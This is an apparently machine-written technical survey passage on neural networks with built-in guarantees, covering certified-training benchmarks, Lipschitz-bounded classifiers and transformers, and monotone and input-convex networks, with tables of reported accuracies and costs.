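| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, SABR | 47.96% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
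| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, MTL-IBP | 47.96% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

Poor tuning therefore caused some of the accuracy gap. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, another SABR setting reached 81.96% natural accuracy and 64.11% certified accuracy. Its natural accuracy was 9.3 points below that of unconstrained training, while the MTL-IBP network from CTBench was 12.5 points below with almost the same certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR came within 6 points of unconstrained training. The large improvement in CROWN-IBP may be due to the method as well as the settings, because Kaulen and colleagues ran it without loss fusion on CIFAR-10.

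IBP and CROWN-IBP did better when training kept more weight on the ordinary loss on unaltered images. The gradual shift from that loss to the certified one turned out to be important, though many recent studies had dropped it. A longer warm-up also helped IBP.

At larger radii, better tuning mostly helped the older methods. In CTBench, MTL-IBP's natural accuracy at 8/255 was 5.8 points higher than IBP's, at about the same certified accuracy. With the new settings, the difference was 3.2 points. The effect was similar on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Published certified error was 6.90% for IBP and 6.38% for the best newer methods. When Mao and colleagues tuned all the methods alike, these fell to 6.20% and 6.05%.

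No method was best in every setting. SABR tended to give the highest natural accuracy at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, while MTL-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, each of the four methods gave some of the best trade-offs, IBP and CROWN-IBP at higher natural accuracy and SABR and MTL-IBP at higher certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant, because results varied by about that much between random seeds.

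All these figures are somewhat optimistic. Researchers commonly choose their settings on the same test images used for the final score, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. They also repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images for validation. At 2/255, every front was strictly worse than the one from tuning on the test set. Holding back those images may also have left less data for training, but they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified networks perform on new images.

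### Corrupted images

Certified networks can do relatively well on images with types of corruption that were absent from their training data. Mao and colleagues tested this on corrupted versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They divided each network's accuracy on the corrupted images by its natural accuracy, so a value of 1 means the corruption did not reduce accuracy.

Certified training improved this ratio over unconstrained training for local damage such as noise, blur and pixelation. It did worse on changes to the whole image, such as brightness and contrast. That fits the guarantee, which covers only small changes to each pixel. Brightening an image can change its pixels by far more than that, even when a person would hardly notice. Adversarial training had broadly similar strengths, but did better than certified training on added stripes and worse on images reduced to their edges.

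A network with a higher ratio of corrupted to natural accuracy can still classify fewer corrupted images correctly. On MNIST, a higher ratio usually does mean more correct answers, because the natural accuracies are almost equal. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a certified network with 54% natural accuracy and a ratio of 0.9 would classify about 49% of corrupted images correctly. An unconstrained network with 91% natural accuracy and a ratio of 0.7 would classify about 64% correctly.

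## Networks whose sensitivity to input changes is limited

A network with a known limit on its sensitivity does not need the verifier that certified training uses to prove each prediction robust. If its output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, a single prediction is enough to calculate how far the input can change without altering that prediction. The limit holds for every possible input, including those unlike any training example.

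### Lipschitz bounds and spectral norms

A function f has a Lipschitz bound L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The double bars mean the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The smallest valid L is the function's Lipschitz constant, and a function with a bound of 1 is 1-Lipschitz.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's length. This equals the matrix's largest singular value. ReLU and most other activation functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

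The bounds of successive layers multiply. If ten layers each have a spectral norm of 1.26, the network has a bound of 1.26¹⁰, or about 10.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting guarantee for a classifier. Its prediction cannot change within a radius of

margin / (√2 × L),

where the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the top score falls while its rival rises. With a margin of 0.5, the radius is 0.35 if L = 1 but only 0.035 if L = 10. As in certified training, the guaranteed prediction may still be wrong.

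This radius limits the total length of the change, whereas the radii in certified training limited the change to each coordinate. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, which allows a change of 36 brightness steps in one colour value, or about 0.65 steps in each of the image's 3,072 colour values. A limit of 2/255 per coordinate allows changes up to about three times as long, so certified accuracies for the two kinds of guarantee are not comparable.

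The product of the layer bounds can be far above the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two coordinates and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. According to Brau and colleagues, multiplying the norms of an ordinary trained network typically gives a very pessimistic bound. Even a better estimate might not give a useful radius, because ordinary training does nothing to move the decision boundary away from the data. Researchers therefore limit each layer's norm during training and choose a loss that rewards large margins.

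### Enforcing the limit, and the extra work

Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. Power iteration can estimate this norm during training by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. Each round takes only two matrix-vector products. But the division shrinks all singular values by the same factor, so 2, 1 and 0.2 become 1, 0.5 and 0.1. A signal scaled by 0.5 in each of ten layers shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size.

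Orthogonal layers avoid this fading. All their singular values equal 1, so they preserve the length of every vector. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, describe a widely used algorithm by Björck and Bowie that turns a matrix A into an orthogonal one by repeating the update

A ← A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)),

where I is the identity matrix. Each round changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87 and then 0.98 in three rounds. Prach and colleagues write that three rounds are often enough during training, while the finished network may need around 15. Three rounds take six matrix products per layer in every step. The backward pass also has to go through each round, so the intermediate matrices take up memory.

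*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) simplifies this by rescaling the weight matrix so that its norm is at most 1. Training then brings the matrix close to orthogonal.

A third option is to cap the singular values, lowering only the large ones. Calculating them exactly is slow, so Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, use polynomials. For a weight matrix W, the product WWᵀW has the same singular vectors as W, but its singular values are cubed. Their soft cap subtracts α times this product from W, then adds α times the same product computed from the resulting matrix. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while a value of 0.2 hardly changes. The cap takes four matrix products per layer and is applied after the gradient step, so the backward pass does not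 go through it.

The extra work in all these methods depends on the size of the weight matrices and not on the number of examples in a batch, so it should make up a smaller share of the total computation when batches are larger. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, measured this by building the same network, which labels every pixel of an image, once from unconstrained layers and once from 1-Lipschitz layers.

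| Batch size | Unconstrained | 1-Lipschitz | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 images | 12.58 batches/s | 5.33 batches/s | 2.36 times |
| 100 images | 3.94 batches/s | 3.62 batches/s | 1.09 times |

Dilution explains only part of the improvement. The constraint added about 0.11 seconds per batch at the smaller size, and the same addition at the larger size would have slowed training by a factor of about 1.4. The measured addition was only 0.02 seconds, so the hardware probably also ran more efficiently. Massena and colleagues trained their networks with batches of eight images. They give no timing for batches that small, and the slowdown may be larger there.

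### Why a classifier need not lose accuracy

Suppose a network has one input, with a target of −1 at x = 0 and +1 at x = 0.5. An unconstrained network can fit both targets exactly with f(x) = 4x − 1. The two outputs of a 1-Lipschitz network can differ by at most 0.5, the distance between the inputs, so its best fit is −0.25 and +0.25. Each output misses its target by 0.75, which gives a squared error of 0.5625 per point. If the task is to predict the numbers themselves, the constraint makes this error unavoidable.

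If only the sign matters, both answers are right. The constrained function, x − 0.25, is the unconstrained one divided by 4, so both change sign at x = 0.25. They also have the same guaranteed radius, which for a single score is the size of the output divided by L. This is 0.25/1 for the constrained function and 1/4 for the unconstrained one.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, applied this argument to classifiers in general. Every ordinary feed-forward network has a finite Lipschitz constant, even if its value is unknown. Dividing the network's scores by that constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same predictions. They also proved that when the classes are some positive distance apart, there is a 1-Lipschitz network that makes no mistakes. To test how much such networks can fit, they randomly labelled the images in CIFAR-100, which has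 100 classes. A 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% accuracy on these images, which it could only do by memorising their labels.

The argument is about functions, but training limits each layer separately. The earlier ReLU network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its two layers each have a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms bounds the network's Lipschitz constant at 2, although |x| is 1-Lipschitz. Scaling each layer to a norm of 1 reduces the output to |x|/2, so the network fits |x| less well because the bound is conservative.

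The GroupSort activation function, which Béthune and colleagues use, removes the loss in this case. It sorts its inputs in pairs instead of replacing negative values with zero. A layer of norm 1 can produce x/√2 and −x/√2, GroupSort sorts these into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and another layer of norm 1 can combine them to give exactly |x|.

### How the loss function affects the fit

Béthune and colleagues blame much of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz classifiers on the loss. The usual loss for two classes, with labels y = −1 and y = +1, is

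log(1 + e^(−τ·y·f(x))),

where the temperature τ is normally 1. An unconstrained network can bring this loss as close to zero as it likes by enlarging its scores. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot make two nearby points' scores very different, so the choice of τ affects which errors it makes.

Suppose nine training examples with label +1 lie at x = 0, and one example with label −1 lies at x = 0.5. With temperature τ = 1, the 1-Lipschitz function with the lowest average loss outputs about 2.26 at x = 0 and 1.76 at x = 0.5. It therefore misclassifies the −1 example, although another 1-Lipschitz function could classify all ten correctly. With τ = 20, the best outputs are about 0.30 and −0.20, which classify all ten correctly. The −1 example is classified correctly once τ exceeds about 5.7.

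Raising τ too far weakens the guarantee. At τ = 1,000, an output of 0.01 on the correct side already has a loss below 0.0001. The gradient is then almost zero, so training does little to widen the margin. A lower τ favours large margins but can lead to underfitting.

With suitable settings, Béthune and colleagues trained a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network to 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. They plot the accuracy of an unconstrained network but do not give the number. The unconstrained CNN7 in the previous section, which is a different network, reached 91.27% on the test images.

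### What the measured gaps add to the argument

Massena and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz segmentation network on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, for accuracy alone, with a high temperature.

| Network | Pixels labelled correctly | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 94.41% | 64.55% |
| 1-Lipschitz | 92.07% | 51.80% |

For each class, the overlap is the number of pixels correctly assigned to the class divided by the number that belong to it, are assigned to it, or both. The mean weights every class equally, so a class with few pixels counts as much as the road. The constrained network lost 2.3 points of pixel accuracy but 12.8 points of mean overlap, which suggests that it did worst on small or rare objects.

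Massena and colleagues also found this network's decisions too brittle for meaningful guarantees, so they used a lower temperature for the networks they certified. Even then, the guaranteed overlap for people fell from 47.4% on unaltered images to 31.8% for changes of length 0.01 and 3.8% for changes of length 0.1, which is tiny for an image with more than a million pixels. The true worst-case overlap may be higher, because the calculation includes changes to the output that no change to the input can produce.

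Several researchers regard the loss of fit as underfitting. According to *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), it generally seems harder for these networks to fit the training data than to generalise from it. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, write that earlier models often underfit even a dataset as small as CIFAR-100. Béthune and colleagues had already fitted random labels on the same images, so the Lipschitz limit itself does not prevent a close fit. The difficulty is fitting the data with usefully wide margins when each layer must obey its own limit.

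### Transformers with a Lipschitz bound

Language models are a harder test, since most use the standard transformer, which has no finite Lipschitz bound because its attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Newhouse and colleagues therefore had to change the architecture as well as constrain its weights.

A transformer adds the output of each block to the block's input. Even if the block is 1-Lipschitz, this addition can double the bound, and the doubling repeats at every layer. Newhouse and colleagues used a weighted average instead:

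(1 − 1/N) × input + (1/N) × block(input),

where N is the number of such connections. The average stays 1-Lipschitz if the block is. They also reduced the scale of the attention scores, divided the activation function by its steepest slope, and removed the normalisation layers that usually keep training stable. After every step, they reset the weights to satisfy a maximum norm.

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text from the web. Their baseline came from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. They measured the size of a vector by the root mean square of its entries rather than by its length.

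| Maximum norm per layer | Constraint | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| 1 | spectral normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| 8 | soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| 8 | spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
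| 16 | spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

The transformer with a bound of 10 predicted barely half as many tokens correctly as the baseline. Its loss corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.6% for the correct token, compared with 3.8% for the baseline. To match the baseline, a constrained transformer needed four times as many training tokens and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The baseline trained in about three minutes on eight H100 GPUs, but Newhouse and colleagues give no training times for the constrained models.

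A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ has no practical value. Even if the top score exceeded the second-highest by 100, the bound would guarantee an unchanged prediction only for input changes up to about 10⁻²⁶². 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1 cannot represent changes smaller than about 10⁻¹⁶. Dividing the scores by 10²⁶⁴ would make the model 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction, as Béthune and colleagues argue, but it would shrink the margins by the same factor.

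The bound is so large because it multiplies the worst cases of all the layers together. Suppose the transformer has 12 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, so that N = 24. With a maximum norm of 16, the two matrices in a feed-forward block can together magnify a change up to 256 times. After the weighted average, each feed-forward block multiplies the bound by 23/24 + 256/24, or about 11.6, and all twelve together multiply it by about 6 trillion. The attention blocks increase it far more, because the bound for attention grows with the largest possible size of its inputs, which is also a product over the earlier layers.

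The actual activations were far below these limits. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest was 160 in the constrained model and 148,480 in the baseline. The constrained model's small activations may allow it to run with less precise arithmetic, but they were measured on sampled text, and other inputs could produce larger ones. The constraint also kept training stable; without weight limits, the same architecture diverged.

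The experiment does not show how much sensitivity text prediction requires. The true Lipschitz constant of the 39.5% model is unknown and could be far below the calculated bound of 10²⁶⁴, so a tighter calculation might improve the guarantee without changing the model. It is also impossible to tell how much of the accuracy lost by the model with a bound of 10 was unavoidable.

### How the optimiser changes the trade-off

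The optimiser turns gradients into weight updates. Newhouse and colleagues compared AdamW, a standard choice, with the newer Muon. They trained 1,600 small networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text, and Muon consistently gave both a lower loss and a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW.

They suspect that the reason is the size of the updates. Muon keeps the spectral norm of each update at or below the learning rate η, which turns ordinary weight decay into a strict limit. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at every step, where λ sets its strength. If the norm is w, one step can raise it to at most

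w(1 − λη) + η,

and this equals w when w = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a norm that starts below 10 can never exceed 10. AdamW gives no such guarantee, because it does not control the spectral norm of its updates. Its updates also tend to concentrate in a few directions, so one step can greatly enlarge a single singular value.

In one pair of CIFAR-10 networks, both with about 45% accuracy, the sensitivity bound was 15.2 with Muon and the soft cap and 7,618.8, about 500 times as high, with AdamW and weight decay. The first network also kept more of its accuracy under attack. The choice of optimiser may not explain the whole difference, because the two networks also had different weight constraints.

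Small transformers lost little or no accuracy. One with a sensitivity bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may have been poorly tuned. Accuracy fell sharply only with the bigger model on web text.

### Why smooth fitting needs more parameters

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a theoretical reason why Lipschitz networks may need to be large. In classical theory, a model needs about as many parameters as training examples to fit every target exactly. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting the data smoothly, with a small Lipschitz constant, takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 3,072 input dimensions, the requirement rises from about 50,000 parameters to about 154 million.

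The theorem assumes that the weights are not too large and that the targets contain noise, which the model also fits. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which roughly means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of them. Any one such function is very unlikely to match the noise on all the examples, so fitting the noise requires a huge set of candidate functions, and therefore many parameters. The CIFAR-10 figure is only a rough guide, because it ignores constant factors and real images probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

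Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a weaker result for any data in a bounded region. A network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of √(n/p), so halving this lower limit takes four times as many parameters. They also found a lower limit of order n^(1/d), where d is the number of inputs, that applies however many parameters the network has. With 10,000 examples and two inputs, this limit is of order 100, because the points are so close together that the network's output must change steeply to fit neighbours with different noise. For CIFAR-10, the same expression is about 1.004 and has no practical effect.

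These theorems concern the loss, not the number of correct answers, so they do not contradict Béthune and colleagues. The two-point classifier above labels both points correctly without fitting its targets. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a later extension from squared error to common classification losses. A small network that cannot fit the noise smoothly has a higher training error, but it is not necessarily worse on new data.

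### Scaling 1-Lipschitz image classifiers

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had no more than 32 million. Previous methods rebuilt every orthogonal matrix from other parameters in each step. Their method, LipNeXt, instead starts with an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at every update. Calculating a rotation exactly is slow, but a small one can be approximated with the first few terms of a series. This adds at most five matrix products per update. The approximation introduces small errors, so LipNeXt uses an exact calculation to make the matrices orthogonal again after each epoch.

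LipNeXt's architecture is very restricted. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, wrapping around at the image's edges, preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly flip the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts of some channels, sideways or up and down, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

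The next table gives results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for networks trained without extra images. Hu and colleagues measured the time on a machine with eight H100 GPUs and trained separate networks for the two radii.

| Model | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Natural / certified at 36/255 | Natural / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
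| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The smaller LipNeXt model trained faster than BRONet despite having almost 12 times as many parameters. Numerical precision explains some of the speed difference. LipNeXt uses 16-bit numbers, while LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format and needed 32 bits. BRONet uses complex numbers, which require about as much memory and computation as 64-bit arithmetic.

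Doubling the parameters from 1 to 2 billion doubled the training time and added only about one point to each score, although Hu and colleagues write that the gains do not level off as the model grows. Earlier increases in size had more effect. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised natural accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. The rise in both scores suggests that the narrower networks were underfitting.

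On CIFAR-10, larger networks eventually overfitted. Increasing the number of parameters from 64 to 256 million raised natural accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. After Hu and colleagues added synthetic training images, a network with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% natural accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

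They report no unconstrained baseline for any of these datasets. LipNeXt's 92.7% is slightly higher than the unconstrained CNN7's 91.27%, but LipNeXt had far more parameters and also used the synthetic images, which might have improved CNN7 too.

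## Networks that must be monotone or convex

Lipschitz networks get their guarantee by limiting how much each layer can magnify a change. Restricting the signs of the weights instead guarantees monotonicity, which means the output never falls as a chosen input rises. A lender may need this so that a higher salary never reduces the loan an applicant can get, and a drug-response model may need it so that the predicted effect never drops as the dose goes up. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) lists credit scoring and patient medication among the uses where legal, ethical or safety concerns call for monotone models.

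### How non-negative weights guarantee monotonicity

A network is monotone if it has no negative weights and its activation functions never decrease. When an input rises, every neuron in the first layer rises or stays the same, and so does every neuron in each later layer, including the output. This argument holds for every possible input, so the network needs no verifier.

Training such networks hardly differs from ordinary training. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) defines them to calculate with the absolute value of each weight, while gradient descent adjusts the original weight, which can have either sign. Runje and Shankaranarayana's version also handles features with different requirements. Its first layer gives non-positive weights to features that should lower the output and unrestricted weights to features with no requirement,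 while its later layers keep non-negative weights.

### Why ReLU networks also become convex

A ReLU network with non-negative weights is convex as well as monotone, even if the user wanted only monotonicity. ReLU is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as its input rises. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to one. The network's output can therefore never level off after a rise.

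Suppose the training data are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). They never fall, so the intrinsic loss of fit is zero. But convexity limits the middle output to the average of the outer two, and the middle target is 1 while that average is 0.5. The best the network can do is the straight line 1/6 + x/2, which gives 0.167, 0.667 and 1.167. Its mean squared error is 0.056, all of it loss of fit from conservatism, and neither more neurons nor longer training can reduce it. An unconstrained network can fit all three points with

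ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

which is monotone despite its negative weight.

Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give √x as another example. Any ReLU network with non-negative weights, whatever its size, differs from √x by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1.

### Activation functions that remove the restriction

The oldest remedy replaces ReLU with a bounded function such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Sigmoid networks with non-negative weights and enough layers can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded region. But they are hard to train because the sigmoid is almost flat at both ends, so very little gradient passes back through it there.

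Non-negative weights make this worse. For example, a neuron might have 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and random starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. With mixed signs, the weights largely cancel and their sum is typically about 1 in size. If the network uses their absolute values, the sum is about 8, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.0003 instead of its maximum of 0.25.

Runje and Shankaranarayana keep ReLU but add two functions derived from it. One is its reflection, −ReLU(−x), which equals x for negative inputs and 0 otherwise. The other limits its input to between −1 and 1. Each layer uses all three functions, on different neurons. The reflection alone can fit the small example, since 1 − ReLU(1 − x) passes through all three points. This method adds no parameters, but the user must choose how many neurons get each function.

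Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that the bounded function is unnecessary. Four layers with non-negative weights can approximate any monotone function if the activation functions alternate between one that levels off on the left, such as ReLU, and one that levels off on the right, such as its reflection. Two such layers can compute

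ReLU(1 − ReLU(−αx)),

which is 0 up to x = −1/α, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. A large α makes this almost a step, and the proof builds the required function from steps.

ReLU therefore works if all the weights are non-positive instead. With an even number of layers, the sign changes cancel and the network remains monotone. The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is such a network, with two weights of −1.

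This network can approximate the right functions but may not learn them. If the constants start at zero and the inputs are positive, every neuron in the first layer outputs 0 and the gradient vanishes. Sartor and colleagues therefore allow weights of either sign and use each weight's sign to choose its activation function. A positive weight multiplies ReLU(x) and a negative weight multiplies ReLU(−x), so both products are non-decreasing. The simplest implementation needs a second matrix multiplication per layer, but they saw no slowdown in the networks they tested.

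### Lattices and Lipschitz networks

A lattice is a look-up table that stores an output for each point on a grid and interpolates between them. The function is monotone in a feature if the stored values never fall as that feature increases. A lattice with grid points at 0, 1 and 2 would fit the small example exactly, but ten features with two grid points each need 1,024 stored values. Deep lattice networks therefore combine many small lattices with simple functions that rescale the features. Runje and Shankaranarayana describe them as the most widely used method in practice, but say they are rigid and need many parameters. On COMPAS, the criminal records dataset, the lattice network had 31,403 parameters and their own network had 2,317.

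*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) starts from a Lipschitz network g, whose slope always lies between −λ and λ. Adding λx gives g(x) + λx, whose slope lies between 0 and 2λ, so it never decreases. The resulting network can be convex in some places and concave in others, but it cannot fit data that rise more steeply than 2λ.

### Training with a penalty, then verifying

Liu and colleagues retrain with a larger penalty until they can prove that the network is monotone, and they don't restrict the signs of weights. Positive and negative weights can therefore offset each other, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). In four of their networks, between 28% and 43% of the paths from monotone features to the output had a negative effect, so these networks would have failed a simple check of the weights' signs.

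An exact check of a deep network needs a yes-or-no variable for every path through the hidden neurons, which is 8,000 variables for three layers of 20 neurons. Checking the network in two-layer blocks avoids this, but Liu and colleagues also limited every second hidden layer to 20 neurons. For a dataset with 276 features, they compressed the non-monotone features to ten numbers because random sampling covers a high-dimensional region poorly. Like sign limits, these measures restrict the network.

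Compared with non-negative networks of the same structure, their networks raised accuracy from 67.3% to 68.8% on COMPAS and from 64.7% to 66.3% on chest X-rays, but only from 65.1% to 65.2% on loan defaults. The gains are consistent with non-negative weights being too restrictive. However, Sartor and colleagues later reached 69.3% on COMPAS with non-negative weights and sigmoids, so the problem may have been convexity or poor tuning rather than the sign constraint.

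### Accuracy on tabular benchmarks

The tool COMET retrains a network on examples where it breaks monotonicity, then corrects any remaining violations at prediction time. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) compared COMET with an unconstrained network on several datasets, including two in the table below. The columns for Auto MPG (fuel economy of cars) and Blog Feedback (number of comments on blog posts) show error, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracy.

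| Method | COMPAS | Blog Feedback | Loan defaults | Auto MPG | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | not reported | not reported | not reported | 9.33 | 85% |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 0.154 | 65.2% | 10.31 | 89% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 0.161 | 65.1% | 13.34 | 86% |
| Penalty, then verification | 68.8% | 0.158 | 65.2% | not reported | not reported |
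| COMET | not reported | not reported | not reported | 8.81 | 86% |
| Mixed activations | 69.2% | 0.154 | 65.3% | 8.37 | 89% |
| Lipschitz monotone network | 69.3% | 0.160 | 65.4% | 7.58 | 90% |
| Activation chosen by sign | 69.5% | 0.149 | 65.4% | 7.34 | 94% |

Most of the monotone networks match or beat the unconstrained one where a comparison is possible. The evidence is weak because the figures come from several papers and the unconstrained error on Auto MPG varied by 3.22 between data splits. Runje and Shankaranarayana also averaged only the best five of ten runs, which makes their method look better than it would if they had averaged all ten.

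COMPAS and the loan data are weak tests of conservatism. A Lipschitz monotone network with 37 parameters reached 69.3% on COMPAS, and one with 69 parameters reached 65.3% on loans. If such small networks do as well as those with thousands of parameters, the tasks need little of the flexibility that a constraint might remove.

None of these comparisons measures training time against that of an unconstrained network. Methods that build in monotonicity use only gradient descent, so they avoid the repeated training runs and proofs that Liu and colleagues' method requires. COMET looks for two counterexamples per training example in every epoch, which means up to 80 solver queries per example over its 40 epochs. It searches around known examples because this is much faster than searching the whole input space. For one feature of Auto MPG, finding the worst violation anywhere in that space took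 48 minutes, while correcting predictions added only a few seconds.

### How many neurons a monotone network needs

A method that can approximate every monotone function may still need a very large network. Mikulincer and Reichman studied networks of threshold neurons, which output 1 if their input is at least zero and 0 otherwise. They proved that a four-layer network with non-negative weights can fit any n monotone data points exactly using dn + 2n neurons, where d is the number of inputs. For 10,000 points and ten inputs, that is 120,000 neurons.

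Some datasets require at least n neurons in the first layer. One example is a sequence of points in which no input falls and the target rises at every step. Some first-layer neuron has to switch on between each point and the next, and with non-negative weights it then stays on, so each neuron can separate only one consecutive pair. A neuron with mixed signs can switch on and off repeatedly, so it can help to separate many pairs. Ignoring constant factors, unrestricted networks need only about n/d neurons with two layers, or √n with more.

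Requiring non-negative weights can exponentially increase the number of neurons a network needs. Mikulincer and Reichman constructed a monotone function of d inputs that an unrestricted network can approximate as closely as desired with a number of neurons that grows polynomially with d. A network with non-negative weights needs at least e^(d^α) neurons, for some α above zero, to approximate the function even to within 1/2. The proof uses negative weights as the counterpart of NOT gates in logic circuits. It builds on the result that a certain monotone function has a small circuit with NOT gates but needs an exponentially large one without them.

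The theorem shows that non-negative weights can make a function impractical to learn, even when the data are monotone and the method can in principle represent the function. It concerns a specially constructed function and threshold neurons, so it does not predict the size of a credit model. On the tabular benchmarks, networks that were monotone by construction were often very small.

### Input-convex networks

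Sometimes convexity is the property a user wants. If an engineer will later search for the input with the lowest predicted cost, a convex model ensures that the search cannot get stuck at a false minimum. An input-convex network computes each hidden layer as

ReLU(A × previous layer + B × input + constants),

where A has no negative entries but B can have any signs. The first layer has only the B term. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is convex without being monotone.

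With enough layers, this architecture can approximate any convex function on a bounded region, because the maximum of enough linear functions can do so. The maximum of two linear functions a and b is a + ReLU(b − a), which the architecture allows, and further layers can include more linear functions in the same way.

Training is harder, partly because the usual random starting weights do not suit a matrix A with no negative entries. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, taking the absolute values of the weights multiplied the typical value by about eight, so three such layers multiply it by about 500. The neurons within a layer also start with nearly equal values, so they initially carry almost the same information. Negative starting constants can offset the growth, but they are another setting to get right.

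In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) trained input-convex networks on 1,000 noisy observations of a convex function with two to five inputs. The networks were convex in every case, but they had a higher training error than the alternatives, which included an unconstrained network. Wiedemann and colleagues describe this as underfitting in the two- and three-input cases and link it to slow training. The true function is convex, so it does not conflict with the constraint. Part of the gap may still be harmless, since an unconstrained network can lower its training error by fitting noise.

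### Neural slack variables

Wiedemann and colleagues also propose a way to train an ordinary network towards a shape constraint, which is a condition on a function's slopes or curvature, such as monotonicity or convexity. A penalty has no effect wherever the network already satisfies the constraint, so further fitting to the data can make the network violate it again, which they call constraint drift.

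Their remedy trains a second network, s, whose output is always positive. For monotonicity, the loss gains a term proportional to the average of

(slope of f(x) − s(x))².

The two networks adjust to each other, and f's slope becomes positive as it approaches s. The second network is too small to match the slope exactly, so the extra term keeps influencing f after the violations are gone.

Wiedemann and colleagues tested monotonicity on 100 noisy observations of a curve that mostly rises but dips slightly in the middle. They ran each method 100 times and checked the slope at 10,000 points.

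| Method | Mean absolute training error | Runs without a measured violation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.078 | 0 | 22.8 s |
| Penalty | 0.092 | 2 | 32.4 s |
| Neural slack variable | 0.096 | 100 | 44.7 s |
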